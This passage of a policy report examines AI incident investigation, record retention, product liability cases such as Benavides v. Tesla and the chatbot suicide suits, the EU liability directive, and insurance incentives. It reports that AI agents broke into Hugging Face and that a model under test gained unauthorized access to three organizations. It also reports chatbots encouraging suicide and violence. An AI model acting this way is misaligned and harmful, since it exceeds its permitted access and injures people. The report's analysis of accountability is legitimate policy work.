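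The board looks for the probable cause of an accident, not for someone to blame, and it cannot fine anyone or order changes. Federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports, which contain findings such as measurements and recorder data. A company can therefore help the board work out what happened without worrying that a jury will see the board's opinion of the cause.

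| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | OpenAI supplied data on request | Board can inspect and compel |
| **Tests** | No access to the main model | Board controls them |
| **Questions** | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Board decides |
| **Company's role** | Hosted the inquiry, commented on drafts and could redact | Lends specialists and may propose findings |
| **Use in damages claims** | No specific bar | Board's report barred; factual reports allowed |

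An AI investigation board would need the same power over tests, so that it could run a model involved in an incident in isolation, with help from the developer's engineers. It would have to rely heavily on those engineers because few outsiders know how a developer's internal systems work. The NTSB handles a similar conflict of interest by having only its own staff do the analysis. The cost seems manageable if the board investigates only a few of the most serious incidents each year and leaves the rest to developers. The Decoder reports a similar proposal by METR, under which companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

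### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission can demand evidence from developers, but it may not have authority over incidents that happen during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The recipients included OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the office's expert advisory panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

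On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

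The legal dispute concerns Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the act "very clearly" does not apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the act during testing itself, but that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny quotes both and adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

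The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. It is less convincing as a reading of the current text, because the exemption depends on when the testing takes place, not on its effects. The act does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is an obstacle to that argument too.

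The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was already on the EU market in July. Whether the act applies could therefore depend on which model took which action, although Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Legislators could avoid this problem by ending the exemption once a model under test reaches a computer system that its developer has no permission to use.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

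After an air accident, American rules require the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB releases them. The rule does not help if a recording has already been overwritten. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours and recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Congress has since passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

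An AI law also needs a rule for ordinary days and a stricter one for after an incident. At all times, developers should keep:

- a record of what each agent did and when, stored where no agent can change it;
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and any safeguards that staff had switched off;
- the network and login records that connect an action to a particular agent;
- security alerts and what staff decided to do about them.

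Once a developer has reason to suspect an incident or near miss, it should stop deleting related material. It should copy any affected system before wiping or replacing it, and keep the model's weights so that investigators can run the model later. These duties should last until the regulator ends them. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to copy the agents' first message board before erasing it on 6 July.

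Existing laws contain two retention periods that could be used for the everyday records. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. California's SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Neither rule is aimed at the logs of internal tests.

Six months is too short a time to keep those logs. A record of the warning on 26 May would have expired on 26 November, before the Commission had opened proceedings. Two years would allow for incidents that developers discover late and regulators take months to examine. It is also how long California gives most injured people to sue.

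Storing the logs would cost a large developer relatively little. If it ran 100,000 agent tests a day and each left a log of five million tokens, or about 20 megabytes, it would accumulate two terabytes a day and about 1,460 terabytes after two years. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $350,000 a year, less than the value of the model use OpenAI gave the investigators for this one inquiry.

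Customers' conversations need a different rule, because a two-year archive of medical questions would be a serious privacy risk. The pharmacy and its developer could delete conversations after six months but keep any that a customer had complained about. Six months would give most injured people time to realize that the app's advice might have harmed them.

The penalty for destroying a required record should be at least as high as the penalty for the most serious violation that the record could have revealed. Otherwise, a developer that expects its logs to reveal a serious violation could save money by deleting them.

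## Proving in court that an AI system caused harm

Someone who sues over an injury has to persuade a court and normally loses if the evidence is missing. They usually have far less money than the company they are suing. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy's app survives the tenfold overdose with permanent liver damage. She has a screenshot of the app's answer, the empty packet of painkillers and her hospital records. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the kind of claim she brings and where she brings it.

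### What a claimant must prove

Under American law, she can bring two main kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, she must show that the pharmacy or the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her injury. Product liability is usually strict, so she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective.

In a ruling on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) described two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

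The screenshot does much to meet the first test, because nobody expects a pharmacy's app to recommend a dangerous dose. To meet the second, the customer could propose an automatic check against each drug's maximum dose. The best evidence that such a check would have worked, or that the developer had considered and rejected one, is in the developer's files.

Florida also requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. The claimant must then show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injury. Courts elsewhere can also require expert testimony in software cases. ClickClaims' *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes how a federal judge in New York ended a woman's case before trial because she had no expert to support her claim that her car's touchscreen caused a crash.

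| Element | What the customer has | What the companies have |
|---|---|---|
| **Carelessness** (negligence only) | The wrong answer | Test results, earlier complaints, release decisions |
| **Defect** (product liability only) | The wrong answer and any outside tests | Model version, instructions, alternative designs |
| **Causation** | Screenshot, packet, medical records | Full conversation and the output of each component |
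| **Injury** | Medical records | Little that she needs |

In this example, secrecy mainly blocks proof of carelessness and defect. Causation is fairly easy to prove because a known drug damaged an organ it is known to damage. Proving causation is much harder in the chatbot cases discussed below.

### How the claimants in Benavides got the crash data

American courts can order each side to hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a claimant may have to do when the other side says the evidence does not exist.

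On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued the next year.

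Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its systems had detected. The claimants started asking for crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it.

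Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the claimants found the data within minutes. Tesla had earlier suggested switching on the computer to see what it contained, but an expert for the claimants testified that this could have started automatic updates and put the data at risk.

The claimants asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Bloom refused both requests in April 2025. She found that Tesla had searched for the data negligently, but not that it had deliberately hidden the data or tried to destroy it. Three months before the trial, the claimants also had all the evidence they had requested. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing the data.

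### What the data showed and what the jury decided

The snapshot showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 160 feet, so braking as soon as it detected the vehicle might narrowly have prevented the collision. Braking from 116 feet would have cut the speed at impact to about 33 miles per hour.

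Tesla used the same data to argue that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 could reliably have braked for the side of a parked vehicle at night. Besides criticising the braking, the claimants argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, although Cadillac's system already prevented this. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first such case in which the victim was someone outside the car.

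In June 2025, Bloom sent the main claims to a jury. She found enough evidence for a jury to treat Autopilot's defects as a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025). McGee had admitted driving unsafely, but that did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom dismissed the claims for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

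In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and awarded a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve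 punishment. The appeal was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The verdict is good evidence that a jury will hold a company partly responsible when a person misuses its automated system. It is less encouraging about access to evidence, because the claimants succeeded thanks to a computer the police had kept, which held a copy of the data. The pharmacy's customer has no such computer, because the model ran on someone else's servers. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract crash data even from a Tesla today, because the company has since tightened its controls.

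### When the records are missing

If a company has lost or deleted evidence, a court may tell the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. For lost electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows it only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Otherwise, the court may only take steps to repair the damage to the other side's case.

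A developer that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, is therefore unlikely to face this penalty. The customer's lawyer should immediately write to both companies asking them to preserve the conversation. A company that deletes it after receiving the letter will find it much harder to deny that the deletion was deliberate.

Tesla fared worse in a separate Florida state court case over the death of a 19-year-old woman. In July 2025, it produced 123,000 pages of test records and related documents four days before a hearing, more than a year and a half after the court had ordered disclosure. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of the orders. (Electrek wrongly attributes it to *Benavides*.) The family asked the court to end the case in its favor, according to Law360's *Tesla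 Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The flyingpenguin blog post *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire* reports that a second judge instead recommended an adverse jury instruction and a further award of legal fees.

A court can also let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. The accident must be of a kind that rarely happens when people are careful, and the defendant must have controlled its cause. The pharmacy's customer could argue that a careful company would never release an app that recommends tenfold overdoses. The developer would reply that language models make occasional mistakes even after thorough testing, and that the pharmacy's instructions may have caused this one. The inference would probably be stronger against the pharmacy, because it controls the whole app.

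Courts apply this rule narrowly. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors they could infer that a motorcyclist was negligent unless he proved otherwise.

A claimant can sometimes avoid the question of reasonable care through negligence per se, which means showing that the defendant broke a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion in which claimants suing OpenAI counted four cases out of eight that used this theory. The theory only works where such a law exists, and the state AI acts mostly regulate paperwork and catastrophic risks rather than errors such as wrong doses.

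### How Europe shifts the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. To rely on the new directive, a customer harmed by an app launched in 2025 might have to argue that a later update changed it so much that it became a new product.

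Suppose the pharmacy launches its app in an EU country in January 2027, and the overdose happens in March. The customer's claim could proceed as follows:

1. **She makes the claim plausible.** The screenshot, the packet and the hospital records should be enough, particularly if an expert can show that the app makes the same mistake again.
2. **The court orders disclosure.** The pharmacy and the developer must hand over relevant evidence that they have, such as the log of her conversation, the model version and the results of dosing tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the companies to present the evidence in an understandable form, so they can't simply send her millions of lines of raw logs.
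3. **The court presumes a defect if a company does not disclose.** It must do the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage. Recommending ten times the correct dose in reply to an ordinary question looks like an obvious malfunction.
4. **The court presumes causation.** Once she has established a defect, the court assumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Liver damage is a typical result of taking too much of some painkillers.
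5. **The court considers whether proof is too difficult.** If she still cannot prove defect or causation after disclosure, the court must presume whichever is missing when two conditions hold. She must face excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, and she must show that the defect or causal link is likely.
6. **The companies try to rebut the presumptions.** The log might show, for example, that she had told the app the dose was for a horse.

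An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. This helps when a company has concealed a defect, but the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on the market.

The directive's disclosure rule is tougher than its American equivalent because the claimant does not have to show that the company hid evidence on purpose. Under this rule, Tesla's careless search in *Benavides* might have led the court to presume that Autopilot was defective, at least until the data was found. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's "disposal", so a developer that has already deleted its logs could argue that it has nothing to disclose and has therefore not breached the duty. The record-keeping duties discussed earlier would close much of this gap.

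The fifth step may help less than it first appears to, because the directive does not define "likely". In countries where judges normally require near certainty, a lower standard would help a great deal. Where the standard is already "more likely than not", the step may add little unless judges read "likely" as a lower standard than that.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer that supplied only a component can do so by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or the instructions of that product's manufacturer. But showing that the defect appeared after launch is no defence if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within the manufacturer's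 control.

### Harms the directive does not cover

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to certain property or data. The customer could recover her medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law provides it. The directive would not help:

- a person who loses money by following a chatbot's bad tax advice;
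- an applicant refused a loan by a biased model, unless the refusal led to a medically recognised illness;
- a company such as Hugging Face, after an AI agent breaks into its systems;
- a freelancer whose work files an agent deletes.

It also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. People whose harms are excluded must therefore rely on ordinary national law, which may give them little help in getting evidence from a developer.

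### Chatbot users who hold the evidence

People who sue over a chatbot often already have the most important document, because the conversation is saved in the user's account. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes several such conversations, including ChatGPT's last messages to Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. A transcript proves what the chatbot wrote, but it does not show whether the company's safety systems detected the danger, what the company knew from earlier cases, or whether it had a safer version available.

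The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Courts assume that a claimant's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury could decide the case.

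In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI is strictly liable. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the death to misuse of ChatGPT. A California court has grouped the case with others for joint handling under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the court paused the cases in February until it assigned a trial judge. The court did not rule on liability in that order.

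The victim may be someone other than the person who used the chatbot. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court can act quickly when a claimant asks for a particular person's conversations. Getting records of how a company tested a model may take far longer, as the search for Tesla's data did.

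### Foreseeability and the duty to warn

In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

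The argument about foreseeability depends on whether OpenAI had to foresee this particular attack or only that some users would ask for help with violence. It could hardly have predicted the attack before the gunman used ChatGPT, but it could have predicted the general risk. OpenAI's defence is strong if he disclosed nothing alarming, but much weaker if its systems flagged his conversations. A court would need OpenAI's records to learn which happened, so it may never find out if it dismisses the case before discovery.

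OpenAI has a stronger argument about warnings. American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crimes, though there are exceptions. In California, for example, a therapist may have to act when a patient threatens an identifiable victim. But a therapist knows the patient, while a chatbot company has to rely mostly on automatic filters. If a filter flagged 100,000 conversations a week and ten of them came from users planning an attack, reporting them all to the police would produce 9,999 false alarms for each real threat.

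A company might have no duty to call the police and still be liable for designing a chatbot that encourages an attack or helps someone plan it. Courts should decide the two questions separately.

### Users' own choices

In *Benavides*, the driver's mistake reduced Tesla's share of the victims' losses to a third. Under the European directive, a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming someone else, so Tesla could have had to pay all $129 million and then try to recover part of it. The directive allows a reduction when the injured person was at fault. This exception matters more for chatbots because the user is often the victim.

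A developer can argue that the user chose to act and may already have been unwell. The family must then persuade a jury that the chatbot was still a substantial factor. Experts can replay the conversation with a safer model to see what it would have written, but they can't test whether the person would then have acted differently. Evidence that rules out other explanations helps. Tech Justice Law (2026), which has filed several of the cases, says that a police investigation into the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib found no family or emotional cause. This supports the family's case but doesn't prove that there was no other cause.

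Someone attacked by a chatbot user has made no such choice. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The claimants must still prove that ChatGPT influenced him.

### Several models in a chain

Suppose the pharmacy's app uses one company's model to interpret questions, a second company's drug database and a third company's model to write the answers. If all three are equally likely to have caused the wrong dose, each supplier has only a 33% chance of being to blame. A customer who sued each supplier separately could lose all three cases, even though the app was plainly defective.

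The European directive avoids this result by making the manufacturer of the finished product liable for defects in its components. The customer can claim her full damages from the pharmacy, which can then pursue whichever supplier was at fault. She can also sue a supplier, but she would have to link the defect to that supplier's component or persuade the court to presume the link. If the companies kept the output of each step, an expert could correct one step at a time and see which correction fixed the dose.

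### Harm spread across many people

Causation is hardest to prove when a product slightly raises the risk of something that also happens without it. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 people in some age group have a psychotic episode each year, and the figure among otherwise similar heavy chatbot users is 40. The chatbot is then responsible for ten of the 40 cases. If *R* is the ratio of the two rates, the chance that it caused any particular case is:

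1 − 1/*R*

Here *R* is 40/30, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one person's illness is 25%. If statistics were the only evidence, all 40 people would lose, although the chatbot had harmed ten of them. If *R* were above 2, everyone who became ill could win, including those who would have become ill anyway. A transcript can help to separate the cases, because a user whose delusions repeat ideas that the chatbot introduced has a better claim than average.

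### The eight state suits

State attorneys general may not have to prove that a company caused one person's illness, because they can instead accuse it of deceiving the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

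Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight states' complaints against OpenAI. The complaints are therefore better read as one set of allegations than as eight independent findings. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with violence. They also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system could be perfect.

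| Case | Allegation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Benavides v. Tesla** | Autopilot's design contributed to a fatal crash | Verdict against Tesla, upheld by the trial judge; appeal pending in summer 2026 |
| **Garcia v. Character Technologies** | The app's design contributed to a boy's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; settled |
| **Raine v. OpenAI** | ChatGPT was defective and contributed to a boy's suicide | Grouped with similar cases; no finding on liability in that order |
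| **Florida State University shooting** | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case |
| **Eight state suits** | OpenAI misled consumers about safety | Filed in October 2026 |

To win, the states must show that OpenAI's public statements about safety were false or misleading. They can collect the statements from its website, but they will need its internal tests and messages to prove that the company knew of risks it didn't disclose. Attorneys general can get these more easily than a single family can, since they usually have legal powers to demand documents and can afford a long dispute over them.

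## Setting damages and insurance so that developers take more care

A regulator has to find out which precautions are possible before it can require them. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to look for precautions, and it usually knows best what they would cost. But this works only if victims are likely to trace the harm to the developer and the developer will have the money to pay them.

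### When a precaution is worth buying

Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to other companies' computers. Isolating the agents better would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance to 4%. This would reduce the expected harm, meaning the average over many years, by 6% of $1 billion, or $60 million a year. If the developer always has to pay for the damage, it takes the precaution, because the expected saving of $60 million exceeds the $40 million cost.

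Now suppose that victims can trace only one such attack in three. The developer's expected saving falls to $20 million, so it does nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. To make up for the attacks that nobody traces, a court would divide the harm by the chance that the developer has to pay:

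$1 billion ÷ 1/3 = $3 billion

The developer then pays triple damages for one attack in three, and the precaution again saves it $60 million.

Tripling the damages does not make a developer take more care if it could not have paid the original $1 billion. Suppose victims trace every attack, but the developer has only $300 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it 6% of $300 million, or $18 million. The saving would be the same if the award were $3 billion or $30 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that a company in this position treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. It takes too little care, and it may also start risky projects that it would avoid if it had to bear the whole loss.

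Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat defendants who never reach court and defendants who can't pay as two separate problems. A single developer can pose both. The table applies the arithmetic to each situation.

| Situation | Developer's expected saving | Buys the $40 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims trace every attack** | $60 million | Yes |
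| **Victims trace one in three** | $20 million | No |
| **One in three, with triple damages** | $60 million | Yes |
| **Every attack traced, but assets of $300 million** | $18 million | No |
| **One in three, triple damages, assets of $300 million** | $6 million | No |

If victims trace every attack, the developer needs assets of about $667 million for the precaution to save it money. If they trace one in three and the court triples the damages, it needs $2 billion. Higher damages can therefore make large developers take more care when their agents are hard to identify, but they have little effect on small developers.

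A multiple that is too high also causes waste. If victims trace half of the attacks and the court still triples the damages, the developer saves $90 million in expected damages by preventing $60 million of expected harm. It might spend too much on safety or keep a useful product off the market. A court rarely knows what share of harms goes untraced, though estimates of unreported incidents could give it a rough idea.

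### How courts award punitive damages now

American courts don't use this formula. They mostly consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and sometimes how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell argue that both factors fit poorly with deterrence. They also doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because the money often comes from shareholders and customers rather than the employees responsible.

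In *Benavides*, the jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million for its share of the losses and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of about 5.7 times its share. On the deterrence argument, that total would be right if Tesla could expect to pay for about 18% of similar harms. Under that argument, whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, which is one of the issues on appeal, would hardly matter.

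The pharmacy's app would seldom justify a large multiple, because a customer's screenshot shows where the bad advice came from. A large multiple is much easier to justify when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer from an anonymous internet address, or when the developer tried to hide the harm.

### Character.AI and the order of payment

A developer can look able to pay for harm when it takes a risk but be unable to pay when the claims arrive. Character.AI, the companion-app company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the filing followed lawsuits over the deaths of several underage users. According to Character.AI, a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.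 The bid was around 3% of the company's former valuation.

A bankruptcy filing in the United States automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on specific assets, and the lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy, normally get paid first. Injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A buyer can often acquire the business free of old claims through a court-approved sale, so the product may stay on the market while the people it injured have nobody to sue.

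If $12 million of a $32 million sale went to lenders and costs, and the remaining creditors had claims of $200 million, each would get ten cents on the dollar. A family with a $10 million claim would receive $1 million. The sale price resembles Character.AI's, but the other figures are hypothetical.

Claimants could also lose evidence. Character.AI says that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The exception protects children's privacy, and 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. But families suing over a child's death need the child's chats, so they should ask the bankruptcy court to order them preserved before the sale closes.

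Claimants may still recover money from someone else. Garcia had also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. A liability insurer usually has to pay even when its customer is bankrupt. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites commentary on another suit against Character.AI's owner suggesting that ordinary business policies may already be a first source of cover.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt. Trout chose that amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay might depend on whether their investors stayed calm.

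These estimates used figures from the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. Trout's doubts about Anthropic therefore look weaker now. But the same filing showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. If Anthropic failed, the people it had injured might have to share its assets with very large suppliers.

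Some companies also deliberately hold few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimates that efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. A developer could likewise run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. A liability law can prevent this by making the parent company responsible for what the subsidiary owes to injured people.

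### Why insurance must be compulsory, and when it helps

Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of assets, but the developers that most need it have little reason to buy it. For the developer with $300 million, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, since it has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Of that premium, $70 million would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell concluded that such companies may rationally choose not to buy insurance.

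If the law requires full cover, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions. An insurer that can confirm the developer has isolated its agents will reduce the premium from $100 million to $40 million. The developer will then buy the precaution to save $60 million, as it would if it could pay for the damage itself. If the insurer can't tell whether the agents are isolated, it will charge the same premium either way, so the developer saves nothing by being careful and loses even the weak $18 million incentive it had without insurance.

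*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion more generally. The legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that would exclude some small companies whose work is worth the risk.

An insurer has the same information problem as a regulator, but it can refuse to sell a policy. If a developer needs a policy in order to operate, an insurer can insist on an audit, interviews or a test of the agents' isolation, and the developer has to agree or find another insurer. Some insurers already do this for voluntary policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), for example, ties its cover to an audit against its own standard.

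Insurers may still misjudge what they see. Trout reports that the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk. Trout replies that insurers can also make good practice a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with two-step logins, and that even a crude premium based on the size of the business would discourage developers from releasing products too fast and too widely. The point about crude premiums is persuasive about how much developers release, but such a premium gives a careful developer no discount over a careless one of the same size.

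### What insurers cover now

Ordinary business insurance probably still covers most small AI accidents, often because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI" and have begun to end it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that aggressive AI exclusions are emerging in the policies that protect company directors, and that terms are tightening in cover for employment disputes and media companies.

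Specialist policies are replacing some of this cover, but their limits are low. According to the same survey, the insurer Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers $50 million. HSB, which belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced a policy for small businesses in March. These amounts might cover the harm from the pharmacy's overdoses, but $50 million would pay for only 5% of the damage from the attack in the example.

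Insurance against catastrophes barely exists. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and notes that they also limit the payout on any single claim. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. Trout expects that developers might find no insurer willing to sell them cover much above $500 million.

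### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar shortage when it began to build nuclear power stations. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which requires plant owners to insure against injuries to the public but limits how much they can have to pay. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme pays for an accident:

1. **The plant's own insurance.** Each site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million.
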